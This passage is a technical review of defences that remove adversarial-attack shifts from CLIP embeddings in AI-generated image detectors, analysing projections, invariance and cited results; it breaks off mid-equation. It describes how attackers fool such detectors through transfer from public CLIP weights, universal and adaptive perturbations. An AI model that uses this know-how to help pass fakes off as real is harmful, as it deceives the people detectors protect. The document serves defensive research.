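# Removing attack-induced shifts from vision-language embeddings while preserving real-versus-fake information

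## Detecting fake images from CLIP embeddings, and what it means to remove a shift

AI-generated image detection means telling photographs from pictures made by a generative model. Many detectors classify an image from its embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers produced by a general-purpose vision model, rather than from its pixels. The vision model is often CLIP or one of its successors, trained on images paired with text. The classifier can then be very small, often a single linear layer on top of the embedding.

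Such detectors can be attacked with an adversarial perturbation, which is a small, bounded change to an image's pixels, computed to make a model make a mistake. Adding one to a fake image moves its embedding, and the detector may then classify the image as real. The attack-induced shift is the difference between the embeddings before and after the attack. Several lines of research try to remove this shift or prevent it. But the same few hundred numbers in the embedding also hold the information that separates real images from fake ones, and removing the shift carelessly destroys that information too.

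### CLIP and the frozen-encoder detector

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder that maps a picture to a vector and a text encoder that maps a caption to a vector. A linear projection on each side then maps these vectors into a shared space, where they are scaled to length one. For each batch of N images and their N captions, the model computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs from the internet in batches of 32,768, without labels marking images as real or generated.

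Researchers turned to CLIP for detection because training a whole network on real and fake images generalised badly. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) examines one such network, a ResNet-50 trained on 720,000 images, half real and half from the generator ProGAN. When tested on real images and fakes from a latent diffusion model, a newer type of generator, it correctly labelled 99.6% of the real images but only 3% of the fakes. The network had learned to detect the traces that ProGAN leaves, so it put any image without them in the real class, which Ojha and colleagues describe as a "sink".

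Their remedy was to classify with features that nobody had trained for the task. They froze the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, took its 768-dimensional output z(x) for an image x, and tried two simple classifiers. One finds the nearest stored embedding, by cosine distance, in a bank of real and fake examples and copies its label. The other is a linear layer:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w^\top z(x) + b)$$

The function σ turns the score into a probability that the image is fake, and training adjusts only w and b, fewer than a thousand numbers. With ProGAN as the only source of fakes in training, the linear layer averaged 81.4% accuracy over nineteen test sets, against 69.6% for the better of two ResNets trained end to end. The CLIP transformer, which has the same architecture as the frozen encoder, reached only 60.6% when trained end to end on the same task. Freezing the encoder therefore accounted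 for much of the gain, and any defence that retrains it risks losing that gain.

In *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2023) trained a linear support vector machine on frozen CLIP features from matched pairs, each a real image and a fake generated from its caption. The matching keeps the classifier from relying on subject matter. Ten examples were enough for strong performance, and gains leveled off at around 10,000 pairs. The detector also kept working after resizing, which removes the fine traces that conventional detectors need.

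This method is still used with newer encoders. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026), a linear head on a frozen encoder, trained for two epochs on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, gives state-of-the-art detection on diffusion models absent from training. The average score rises from 92.6 with the encoder MetaCLIP 1 to 96.9 with MetaCLIP 2. The best encoder depends on the test. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) treats DINOv3, an encoder trained without text, as the strong baseline. But *TAP into the Patch Tokens* (2026) found that the CLIP-style encoders SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder beat DINOv3 on the OpenSDI benchmark, which includes partly repainted photographs as well as wholly generated images.

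### What the linear layer picks up

It helps to know what the linear layer relies on, because a defence has to preserve it. In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) built SynthCLIC, a set of real photographs paired with diffusion-generated counterparts, and trained a linear head on CLIP's 1,024-dimensional image vector, taken just before the projection into the shared space. They then used the text encoder to describe directions in words. For a pair of opposite phrases such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail", the difference between the two text embeddings gives a direction, and an image's position along it gives a cue score.

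Within each class, higher "fake" scores went with clean framing (a correlation of 0.33), clean low-light rendering (0.31) and high clarity (0.26). Lower scores went with an instant-film texture (0.30 in size), a documentary look and legible text. In short, the fakes look too well photographed. These are modest correlations spread over many overlapping cues, and they do not establish that the detector uses any one of them. A classifier that received only the 168 named cue scores reached an AUROC of 0.834, against 0.921 for the full vector. (AUROC is the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random real image.)

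The cues also change with the training data. A head trained on SynthCLIC reached a mean average precision, another measure of ranking, of 0.92 on that dataset but 0.42 on CNNSpot, an older benchmark made mostly with generative adversarial networks. Willi and colleagues compared the decision directions learned from the two datasets and found a cosine of −0.21, which means the directions are largely unrelated and slightly opposed. The conflict with the 2026 results on diffusion images is smaller than it seems, because those results stay within one family of generators and use newer encoders. Still, the information that separates real from fake is not one fixed direction in CLIP space, so a removal method that spares the direction learned from one dataset may damage the direction needed for another.

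### Perturbations and the people who compute them

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x, usually limited so that no pixel value changes by more than ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on AI-image detectors, uses ε = 16/255 and 32/255, which allow a change of at most 16 or 32 steps on the 256-step scale of each colour channel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the model's loss, then brings the result back within the limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test.

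For a linear detector the effect takes one line of algebra. Write Δ(x) = z(x + δ) − z(x) for the attack-induced shift. The detector's score changes by

$$w^\top z(x+\delta) - w^\top z(x) = w^\top \Delta(x)$$

Only the part of the shift along w affects this detector, so an attacker who runs PGD against it searches for a shift in that direction. The same direction carries the real-versus-fake signal, so deleting it would remove the attack's effect but also disable the detector. A useful removal method therefore has to exploit some further regularity in the shift. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to look for one, since it reports that the shift in CLIP space is not arbitrary.

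Attackers differ in what they know about the target model. A white-box attacker knows its architecture, parameters and gradients. A transfer attacker doesn't, so they compute δ on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) splits each detector into a feature extractor and a classifier, so that the substitute and target can differ in either part. Other attackers query the target many times and adjust δ based on its outputs.

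In a detector built on CLIP, the encoder's weights are public and the only secret part is a linear layer, which anyone can approximate with a few thousand labelled images. This weakens the argument in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) that white-box attacks are largely unrealistic because deployed systems rarely expose their internals. Results in *RAID* support this point, since perturbations made on one CLIP-based detector transfer strongly to the others.

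An attacker can know the detector without knowing the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using everything known about it. Suppose a defender inserts a cleaning map f between encoder and classifier. Running PGD against the old detector, without f, is a white-box attack on the encoder but not an adaptive attack, which would also compute gradients through f. The difference is large in practice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks.

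### Two labels and a map

Each image in the training set of a removal method has two labels. The authenticity label Y is real or fake. The attack label S records whether, or by which method, someone attacked the image. The aim is a map f such that f(z(x)) carries much information on Y and little on S. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) states the general problem through prediction losses. Let R_Y(f) be the lowest loss that a classifier can reach when it predicts Y from f(z), and R_S(f) the same for S. A good map makes R_Y low and R_S high, for instance by solving

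$$\min_f \; R_Y(f) - \lambda R_S(f)$$

where λ sets how much accuracy on Y one will give up to hide S. Some methods replace R_S with a direct measure of statistical dependence, such as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).

Both terms are necessary. Mapping every embedding to zero removes all information about S, since attacked and clean images become identical, but it also removes all information about Y. *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations* (2021) points out that such constant maps fully satisfy the usual invariance conditions while carrying no information about the input.

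The way the training set pairs the two labels also matters. According to *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (2021), if Y and S are statistically dependent, a representation independent of S must predict Y less well. Attackers have far more reason to disguise fakes than real photographs, and a training set that reflects this contains attacked fakes but no attacked real images. S then carries information about Y, so removing S from the representation also removes some information about Y. Attacking real and fake images in equal proportion removes this dependence from the data, but not the geometric conflict along w.

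The word "adversarial" has two meanings here. In "adversarial perturbation", the adversary is a person who alters images, and adversarial training, in the sense of Mądry and colleagues, means training a model on images altered in this way. In adversarial feature learning, the adversary is a second network trained to predict S from f(z), while f is trained to make that prediction fail. This is one way to raise R_S, and it doesn't require altering any images. Generative adversarial networks also take their name from a second network. A defence can be adversarial in both senses if the second network is trained to distinguish attacked images from clean ones.

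### Distributional and pairwise invariance

"Little information on S" can mean either distributional or pairwise invariance. Under distributional invariance, the features of attacked images, taken together, have the same distribution as those of clean images, so no classifier can predict S from them better than by guessing. Under pairwise invariance, each attacked image has nearly the same features as its own clean version, so that f(z(x + δ)) ≈ f(z(x)) for every x. The difference must be small relative to the distance between the features of real and fake images, since otherwise dividing all features by a thousand would satisfy the condition.

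If the attacked set consists of attacked copies of the clean set, exact pairwise invariance implies distributional invariance. The converse fails, and a feature with only two values is enough to show it. Let half the images be fake and half real, and suppose the feature comes out as follows:

| | Fake image | Real image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | +1 | −1 |
| Attacked | −1 | +1 |

Half the clean images have the value +1 and half have −1, and the same holds for the attacked images. The feature is therefore useless for predicting S, so distributional invariance is perfect. But the attack has flipped the value of every image, so a detector that labels +1 as fake is right on all clean images and wrong on all attacked ones.

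Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use a similar construction and prove the stronger result that no set of independence conditions bounds how often an outcome stays the same under the intervention, even for a yes-or-no outcome.

One repair is to match distributions within each class, attacked fakes to clean fakes and attacked real images to clean real ones. This rules out the case in the table above and guarantees that any detector has the same average accuracy on clean and attacked images, but a detector may still classify a particular image differently after the attack. Suppose a detector catches half of all clean fakes, and an attack swaps the embeddings of the caught half with those of the missed half. The distribution of fakes is unchanged, so the detector still catches half of them. But an attacker who can post either the original or the perturbed version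 of each fake can get all of them past the detector.

Matching distributions within each class can also fail on data from a new source. In *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020) trained classifiers on two synthetic domains and tested them on a third, where the relation between a misleading feature and the label was different. Three methods of this kind scored between 55.9% and 64.7%. A method that pulled together the representations of inputs with the same stable feature scored 77.8%. In attack removal, each attack method corresponds to a domain, so an attack absent from training is a new domain, though this experiment did not include attacks on images.

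*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence for embeddings, from aligning the representations of different models. On real embeddings, matching distributions alone did not bring corresponding items together, but adding true pairs for as little as 1% of the data did. With purely linear maps, distribution matching enforced only equal covariances. In the attack setting, pairs are easy to get because the defender makes each attacked image from a clean one. The reason to settle for distributional invariance is therefore usually that exact pairwise invariance may be too strict, rather than that pairs are lacking. Fawkes and Evans show that in almost all discrete causal models where every variable depends on the intervention, only constant functions are exactly invariant. An attack can move every coordinate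 of an embedding, and practical methods aim for small differences rather than none.

### Measuring what a defence achieves

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the detector labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the same share for attacked images. Robust accuracy means little unless it is reported with the attack, the limit ε and the attacker's knowledge. When an evaluation includes several attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends using the most damaging one for each image, so that an image counts as correct only if the detector labels it correctly under every attack. If the unaltered image is included as one of the options, this rule makes visible the swapping attack described above, which averages do not show.

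Clean accuracy and robust accuracy can each mislead when read alone. On a test set with equal numbers of real and fake images, a constant map gives 50% on both, because the detector then labels every image the same way. The detector in the table has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The constant map therefore scores better on robust accuracy and on the gap between the two figures, even though it removes all the information that distinguishes real images from fake ones.

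Clean accuracy can also understate how much real-versus-fake information remains, because it depends on the threshold at which a score counts as fake. When Ojha and colleagues tuned the threshold of one of their end-to-end ResNets on each test set, which no real user could do, its average accuracy rose from 64.7% to 76.3% without any change to the network. A removal map can shift all the scores in the same way, making the old threshold wrong even though the information survives.

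Retained detection signal is how well real and fake can still be told apart on clean images after the removal step. To measure it, one trains a new classifier on the embeddings after removal, f(z), and reports AUROC or average precision, which need no threshold. Willi and colleagues made a similar measurement on CLIP's own projection into the shared space, a linear map from 1,024 dimensions to 768 that is unrelated to attacks. A linear head before the projection had an AUROC of 0.921, and a new one after it reached 0.893.

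## What adversarial perturbations do to CLIP embeddings

The attack-induced shift Δ(x) differs from image to image. A removal method can work only if these shifts have something in common, such as an average direction, or a small set of directions that contains most of them. It helps to split each shift into the average over all attacked images, m, and a remainder r(x) that belongs to the one image:

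$$\Delta(x) = m + r(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta(x)\|^2 = \|m\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|r(x)\|^2$$

The second equation holds because r(x) averages to zero. A defender can use one fixed operation to subtract m or delete its direction. The remainder r(x) is harder to remove unless it is also confined to a few directions.

### The average shift

Krakover and colleagues attacked images from Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of 200 object classes, and compared their CLIP embeddings before and after. The cosine similarity between an image's two embeddings fell noticeably even for small perturbations. The distance between the centres of the clean and attacked embeddings, which is the length of m, grew steadily with the limit ε, so the attacked embeddings as a group drift away from the clean ones along a rough trajectory.

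They then used the distance to the end of this trajectory to detect attacked images, with ε = 8/255 for attacks with a fixed perturbation limit. The AUROC was 0.94 for FGSM (a one-step relative of PGD), 0.89 for PGD, 0.88 for AutoAttack (a standard suite of attacks), and 0.85 for Square (which uses no gradients). It was only 0.66 for the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) and 0.67 for DeepFool, so attacks don't all shift CLIP embeddings in the same way.

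Krakover and colleagues attribute the difference to how the perturbations look. CW and DeepFool perturbations follow the edges in the image, while the others resemble random noise, to which CLIP is sensitive. Perturbation size may also matter, since CW and DeepFool search for the smallest change that fools the target rather than using a fixed budget. Comparing each image with ten text descriptions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", worked better than using distance. For attacks on one classifier, it scored 0.99 on FGSM but still only 0.77 on CW. Much of the average shift therefore seems to be CLIP's ordinary response to a noisy image.

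These attacks targeted four object classifiers and moved CLIP's embedding only as a side effect, whereas someone attacking a CLIP-based detector steers the embedding on purpose. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) studied direct attacks on CLIP-style models. They summarised each image in 43 measurements, mostly of how strongly its embedding matches a fixed bank of text prompts, and trained a small classifier to recognise attacked images. Although PGD was the only attack in its training data, the classifier recognised four others with AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00, including one that warps the image slightly without adding noise.

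Attacks on CLIP leave a common trace that includes more than a direction in embedding space. Two of the 43 measurements record how far the embedding moves after a slight blur or shift of the image. Adding these two to the basic prompt statistics raised the AUROC from 0.947 to 0.978 in one test. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) similarly reports that weak random noise moves attacked embeddings less than clean ones, while strong noise moves them much more. This stability depends on how the encoder behaves around an image, so no projection of the embedding can remove it. An attacker can suppress part of the trace. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far optimised the attacks against their classifier, its average AUROC fell to 0.79 on one dataset and 0.84 on another.

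Another reason for caution about these figures is that attacked images can be easy to recognise even when m is a tiny part of the shift. Suppose an embedding has 768 coordinates, clean embeddings vary with a standard deviation of 1 along each, r(x) varies independently by the same amount, and m has length 2.5. Position along m then separates attacked from clean embeddings with an AUROC of about 0.93, but m accounts for only 6.25 of the 774.25 units of mean squared shift, or less than 1%. Deleting m would make attacks unrecognisable by this method while leaving nearly all of the shift in place.

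### Within one image and across images

Jang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *T-VSS*, measured how similar the shift is across altered views of the same image. They attacked each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with PGD and made 63 randomly altered views of the clean and attacked versions, using the same alterations for both. For each image, they computed the difference between the attacked and clean embeddings of every view, then compared these differences. Their average cosine was 0.31 for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder, and 0.50 and 0.48 for two transformer encoders. Random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the shift partly survives cropping and similar changes.

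They also measured how the altered views spread around the embedding of the unaltered image. Capturing 90% of this spread took 8 to 10 directions for clean images and an average of 1.5 to 3.4 for attacked images. A likely reason is that altering an attacked image partly disrupts the perturbation, which moves the embedding back in much the same direction each time. This structure is low-dimensional, but each image has its own few directions. A single projection would work for all images only if these directions coincided, and fifty thousand images with two directions each could together span the whole space.

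How consistent the shift is also depends on the attack. According to *ATAC* (2025), a PGD attack that stops early causes smaller shifts than a full-length one, and the differences between altered views are more scattered. A correction method that relied on those differences agreeing had 91.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ordinary PGD and 59.7% against the early-stopped version. Structure measured under a strong attack may therefore be weaker under one that stops once it succeeds.

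Universal perturbations, which apply one pattern of pixel changes to many images, provide evidence of what different images share. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth, 2026) tested a frozen CLIP encoder with a linear real-versus-fake layer, and confined all changes to a strip covering 22% of the image's height. The detector misclassified 5.5% of unattacked fakes as real. One shared pattern raised this to 34.5%, and patterns computed separately for each image raised it to 78%. The shared pattern therefore produced about two fifths of the increase in errors that the per-image patterns did.

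The result shows that under a shared pattern of pixels, the change in the detector's score, wᵀΔ(x), has the same sign for many fakes, although the pattern need not shift every embedding in the same way. Some of the harm is therefore common to many images, and a fixed removal step could in principle address that part. In this experiment, the larger part of the harm depended on the individual image.

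### Frequencies, and transfer between detectors

Perturbations against CLIP-based detectors also differ from those against older detectors. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues, 2024) compared four convolutional detectors with four built on CLIP-style transformers. White-box attacks computed for individual images succeeded every time on all eight. Universal perturbations, which in this study could cover the whole image, succeeded more than 70% of the time.

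De Rosa and colleagues then averaged the frequency spectra of the perturbations. Perturbations against convolutional detectors had most of their energy at medium to high frequencies, which carry fine detail, while those against CLIP-based detectors had it at medium to low frequencies, in a cross-shaped pattern. They attribute the cross to how the transformers in CLIP-based detectors first cut an image into square blocks of 14 or 16 pixels a side.

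A filter strong enough to remove such a perturbation before the image reaches the encoder would probably also remove evidence about authenticity, because the detector uses the same part of the spectrum. When De Rosa and colleagues removed high frequencies from the test images, a CLIP-based detector performed best with a filter bandwidth of only 0.2, while a comparable convolutional detector needed 0.3.

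The different spectra help explain why attacks seldom transferred between the two families. On images from a latent diffusion model, the weaker attacks had very low transfer success. On ProGAN images, success was higher but stayed below 46% for the weaker attacks and 64% for the stronger ones. Within the convolutional family, attacks transferred easily among three detectors but not from those three to the fourth, which shrinks the image in its first layer.

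Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) later separated the causes of transfer in a much larger study, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They then attacked each detector and tested the resulting images on the other 59. On average, AutoAttack images fooled the other detectors 7.2% of the time, and images from a version of CW designed to survive small image changes fooled them 19.5% of the time.

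The attacks' success depended heavily on what the two detectors had in common. Sharing the exact network design raised AutoAttack's success rate by 22 percentage points, and sharing the kind of pretraining raised it by 9. For the CW attack, shared pretraining added 21 points, shared training data 19 and shared design 13. Belonging to the same broad family, convolutional or transformer, added only 4 to 7 points.

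The low averages can also lead a defender to underestimate the risk. Mamede and colleagues found that at least one of the available perturbations fooled a given detector 64.5% of the time, even after excluding perturbations computed on detectors that had the same design or were trained on all of its training data. This is an upper bound, since an attacker without feedback would not know which perturbation to use, but it is far above the average for a single substitute detector.

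None of the six designs was CLIP, but the results still bear on CLIP-based detectors because many of these use the same frozen weights, and so share both design and pretraining. This is consistent with *RAID*, where attacks transferred strongly between such detectors. The results also matter for removal methods, because a map trained on perturbations computed against convolutional detectors would learn to remove a shift that attackers of CLIP have little reason to cause.

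### When real and fake images both move to the "real" side

Access to the shared encoder is enough for a successful attack. In *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations using only the public CLIP model, without access to the detectors they tested. At ε = 8/255, accuracy on fakes fell from 90.8% to 9.4% for the detector Effort and from 96.5% to 14.2% for AIDE. It fell to between 0.5% and 37.6% for the other four detectors, although these had different classifiers on top of the encoder and different training data.

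The attack raised Effort's accuracy on real images from 67.2% to 95.5%, but Effort also labelled 90.6% of attacked fakes as real. On equal numbers of real and fake images, its overall accuracy fell from 79% to 52%, hardly better than guessing.

The direction of the shift explains this better than its size, because only the directed perturbations moved both classes to the same side. When Li and colleagues pushed embeddings away from their starting points in no particular direction, Effort's accuracy stayed at 91.4% on fakes but dropped to 41.1% on real images. The detector SIDA became less accurate on both classes.

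The effect of deleting the average shift m depends on whether the attack moves real and fake images in the same direction or in opposite directions. An attack that maximises a detector's errors pushes fakes towards "real" and real images towards "fake". In a balanced set of attacked images, these movements can cancel along the detector's direction w. If they do, m has no component along w, and deleting it does nothing against the attack. When both classes move towards "real", as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, m has a large component along w. Deleting it then counters part of the attack but also removes part of the signal the detector needs.

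*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) shows that small perturbations can move CLIP embeddings along a direction that helps separate human from AI-generated paintings. The two groups separate substantially along the two directions in which their embeddings vary most, without any training to tell them apart. Asperti altered four generated images, changing no pixel by more than 5% of the brightness range. The changes were nearly invisible, but they moved the embeddings, which have length 1, by 0.21 to 0.40 along the leading direction. Because the test used only four paintings, altered specifically to cause this shift, it shows that such shifts are possible but not that every attack causes them.

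The attack may destroy the real-versus-fake information or only displace it. If every embedding moved by the same vector, real and fake images would keep their relative positions, and subtracting that vector or moving the detector's threshold would restore the original accuracy. If both classes converged on one small region, no later step could fully separate them again. The accuracies reported by Li and colleagues fit either case because they depend on a fixed threshold. Their two-dimensional plots show attacked real and fake images moving towards a shared region, which suggests convergence, but plots of this type distort distances. An AUROC computed on attacked images of both classes would be better evidence.

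### How many directions an attacker can use

Even a removal method that finds the directions of today's attacks has to consider which others remain. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give one reason to expect a great many. They generated images that CLIP matches very strongly to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom", and measured how many dimensions these images fill. The measure, called the participation ratio, uses the variances λ of the images along their principal directions:

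$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The dimension measure equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and the full number of dimensions if the variation is equal in every direction. The generated images filled more than 135,000 of the 150,528 pixel dimensions, while natural images of the same kind filled about 20. A string of meaningless letters gave the same result as a real phrase. Across 18 other networks, those whose generated images filled fewer dimensions were more robust.

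These dimensions are in pixel space, however, and the count does not describe the region around an ordinary photograph because the images started as random noise. The encoder in this experiment compresses each image to 512 numbers, so many different pixel patterns must produce the same shift. A removal method that acts on embeddings has to handle only the shifts.

A bound on the number of usable directions allows a more exact argument. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, in *D4*, take it from earlier work by Tramèr and colleagues and extend it to groups of detectors. The original bound concerns how many mutually perpendicular perturbations can each fool the same model on the same image. Let g be the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input, let γ be the rise in loss that causes an error, and let each perturbation have length at most ε. Treating the loss as linear near the image,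 the number k of such perturbations satisfies

$$k \le \frac{\epsilon^2 \|g\|^2}{\gamma^2}$$

Each of the k perpendicular perturbations raises the loss by at least γ and has length at most ε, so g has a component of at least γ/ε along its direction. The squares of these components add up to at most ‖g‖², so kγ²/ε² ≤ ‖g‖², which proves the bound. If the attacker's best perturbation raises the loss by 5γ, up to 25 perpendicular perturbations can each succeed.

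Hooda and colleagues use their extension to argue for using several detectors instead of one. In their system, each detector receives a different set of the image's frequencies and votes on whether the image is fake. If one "fake" vote is enough to label the image fake, n nearly identical detectors reduce the number of directions by a factor of n, or by n² when the limit applies to each pixel separately. In their experiments, which used networks unrelated to CLIP, going from one detector to four cut the strongest attack's success rate from 93% to 28%, but also lowered average precision on clean images from 98% to 93%.

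The same reasoning carries over to embeddings. For a linear detector the gradient of the score is w. Let ρ be the length of the largest shift that an attacker can cause, and suppose for the moment that the attacker can cause it in any direction. If a defender deletes some directions and w_kept is the part of w that remains, the attacker can still change the score by ρ‖w_kept‖. The attack fails only when this is less than γ:

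$$\|w_{\text{kept}}\|^2 < \frac{\gamma^2}{\rho^2}$$

Suppose again that the attacker has five times the necessary reach, so that ρ‖w‖ = 5γ. Deleting three of the 25 usable directions leaves 88% of the squared length of w and reduces the attacker's reach to about 4.7γ. To stop the attack, the defender would have to delete more than 96% of the squared length of w, and with it most of what the detector uses to recognise fakes. This calculation is optimistic for the defender because it assumes that fakes stay as far from the threshold as before.

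The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the attacker can shift an embedding in any direction. The encoder may restrict the shifts that small perturbations can cause, and measurements by Jang and colleagues suggest that only a few shifts are easy to cause for a single image. Deleting a few directions can therefore help if the encoder confines the shifts of most images to those same directions, or if the attacker computed the perturbation without knowing which directions the defender would delete.

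## Linear projection: discarding the directions that carry unwanted information

The simplest removal method deletes the same few directions from every embedding. Let U be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length one that carry unwanted information. The orthogonal projection that deletes them is

$$P = I - UU^\top$$

For an embedding z, the product UUᵀz is the part that lies along the unwanted directions, and Pz is everything else.

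A linear detector scores the projected embedding as wᵀPz, which equals (Pw)ᵀz because P is symmetric. A projection followed by a linear layer is therefore another linear layer, with no weight on the deleted directions. If the attack-induced shift Δ(x) lies entirely within those directions, then PΔ(x) = 0, and every attacked image has exactly the same features as its clean version, which is called full pairwise invariance. The projection also removes any part of the difference between real and fake images that lies in the deleted directions.

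### Deleting one direction

Suppose that the embeddings of real and fake images form two Gaussian clouds with unit variance in every direction and centres 4 units apart. The best detector measures an image's position along the line between the centres and puts its threshold halfway. Each centre is then two standard deviations from the threshold, so the detector is right on 97.7% of clean images. In *Improving Interpretability and Robustness for the Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Gaintseva, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024) found that a real detector, a logistic regression on CLIP embeddings, also has weights that point in much the same direction as the difference between the average fake and the average real embedding.

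An attack now shifts every fake by the same vector, of length 4, at an angle t to the direction from the fakes to the real images. Each fake moves 4 cos t towards the real images and 4 sin t sideways, but the sideways movement doesn't affect the detector's score. The detector's recall, the share of attacked fakes it still catches, is Φ(2 − 4 cos t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

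Deleting the direction of the shift cancels the attack completely. It also removes the part of the distance between the two centres that lay along that direction, leaving them 4 sin t apart. A new detector with its threshold halfway between them correctly classifies a fraction Φ(2 sin t) of images, whether or not they were attacked.

| Angle t | Recall on attacked fakes, no projection | Recall on attacked fakes, with projection | Clean accuracy, with projection |
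|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 60° | 50% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| 30° | 7% | 84% | 84% |
| 0° | 2% | 50% | 50% |

When the attack direction is 60 degrees from the direction that separates real from fake, projection lowers clean accuracy by about two points and raises recall under attack by 46 points. At 30 degrees, clean accuracy falls by nearly 14 points. At 0 degrees the two directions coincide, so projection removes the information that separates the classes and the detector does no better than chance.

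These figures assume that the defender trains a new linear layer after the projection, or at least sets a new threshold. Suppose instead that the real images lie around the origin and the defender keeps the old layer and threshold. At 30 degrees, the projection lowers the average fake's score from 4 to 1, which is below the threshold of 2. The detector then catches only 2% of fakes, attacked or not, compared with 7% of attacked fakes when there is no defence.

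They also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the projection. An attacker who knows P can shift embeddings in the direction that separates the projected classes. If the encoder allows a shift of 4 in that direction too, recall at 60 degrees drops to 1.2%, compared with 2.3% for the undefended detector under the most damaging attack of the same length. Recall is slightly lower with the projection because the projection brings the classes closer together.

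### Estimating the directions from pairs

In practice the defender has to estimate U from data. They attack n training images and stack the resulting shifts as the rows of a matrix D. Each shift is a difference within a pair, so what the picture shows cancels and only what the attack changed remains. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then factors the matrix:

$$D = A\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in embedding space. The singular values on the diagonal of Σ are ordered from largest to smallest, and the square of each is the total squared shift along its direction. The defender uses the first k columns of V as U because they remove as much of the squared shift as any k directions can.

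SVD ignores the sign of a shift, so opposite movements of real and fake images add up, although they can cancel in the average shift m. Their direction therefore appears near the top of the list. But the detector also uses this direction, and deleting it gives the result in the bottom row of the table.

SVD also ranks directions by the length of the shift along them, which is a poor guide to how much they harm detection. A projection can therefore remove most of the shift and still leave enough to cause many detection errors. In the 60-degree case, the deleted direction might hold only 90% of each shift's squared length, with the rest pointing straight at the real images in the space that remains. The remaining shift would have a length of about 1.3 and would lower recall from 95.8% to 68%.

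Before deleting any directions, the defender can check how much of the separation between real and fake embeddings would survive. If d is the difference between the average fake and the average real embedding, the surviving share is ‖Pd‖/‖d‖, which replaces sin t when several directions are deleted. Deleting k directions unrelated to d from a 768-dimensional embedding reduces the squared separation by a fraction k/768 on average. For 32 directions, a separation of 4 becomes 3.92, and accuracy falls from 97.7% to 97.5%. The number of deleted directions matters far less than their angle to d.

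Even when the angle is favourable, a projection can give the attacked and clean embeddings the same mean but leave their spreads different. A nonlinear classifier could infer the attack label from that difference, which is one reason to use kernel debiasing.

### Keeping only the clean directions: Subspace Defense

A projection can also start from a list of directions to keep. If the columns of V_p are the p directions along which clean data vary most, then V_pV_pᵀz keeps the part of z along them and discards the rest. This removes shifts even from attacks the defender has never seen, provided those shifts have no component along the kept directions.

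*Subspace Defense* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for text classification. The classifier is a fine-tuned version of BERT, a language model that summarises a text as one vector. The attacks replace words with synonyms or misspell them until the classifier makes a mistake.

Zheng and colleagues first compared singular values on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The singular values of the clean vectors fell off quickly, as did those of the differences between clean and attacked vectors, so each set fills only a few directions. The attacked vectors' singular values fell off more slowly, and they concluded that the clean directions and the perturbation directions overlap little. This inference is reasonable, since an attacked vector is a clean vector plus a shift, and the attacked vectors would need no extra directions if both parts used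 the same few. But singular values show only how many directions a set fills, not where those directions point. The comparison therefore does not give the angle between the clean and perturbation directions, and how much clean information a projection removes depends on that angle.

Next they projected the vectors onto the leading directions of the clean vectors. Accuracy stayed high even with very few directions, and robustness improved. Projecting onto the leading directions of the attacked vectors did not improve robustness.

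The final method replaces the fixed projection with a learned one. For a text's vector h, one linear layer compresses it to r numbers and another expands the result back to full length:

$$\hat h = W_2(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The classifier sees only ĥ. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

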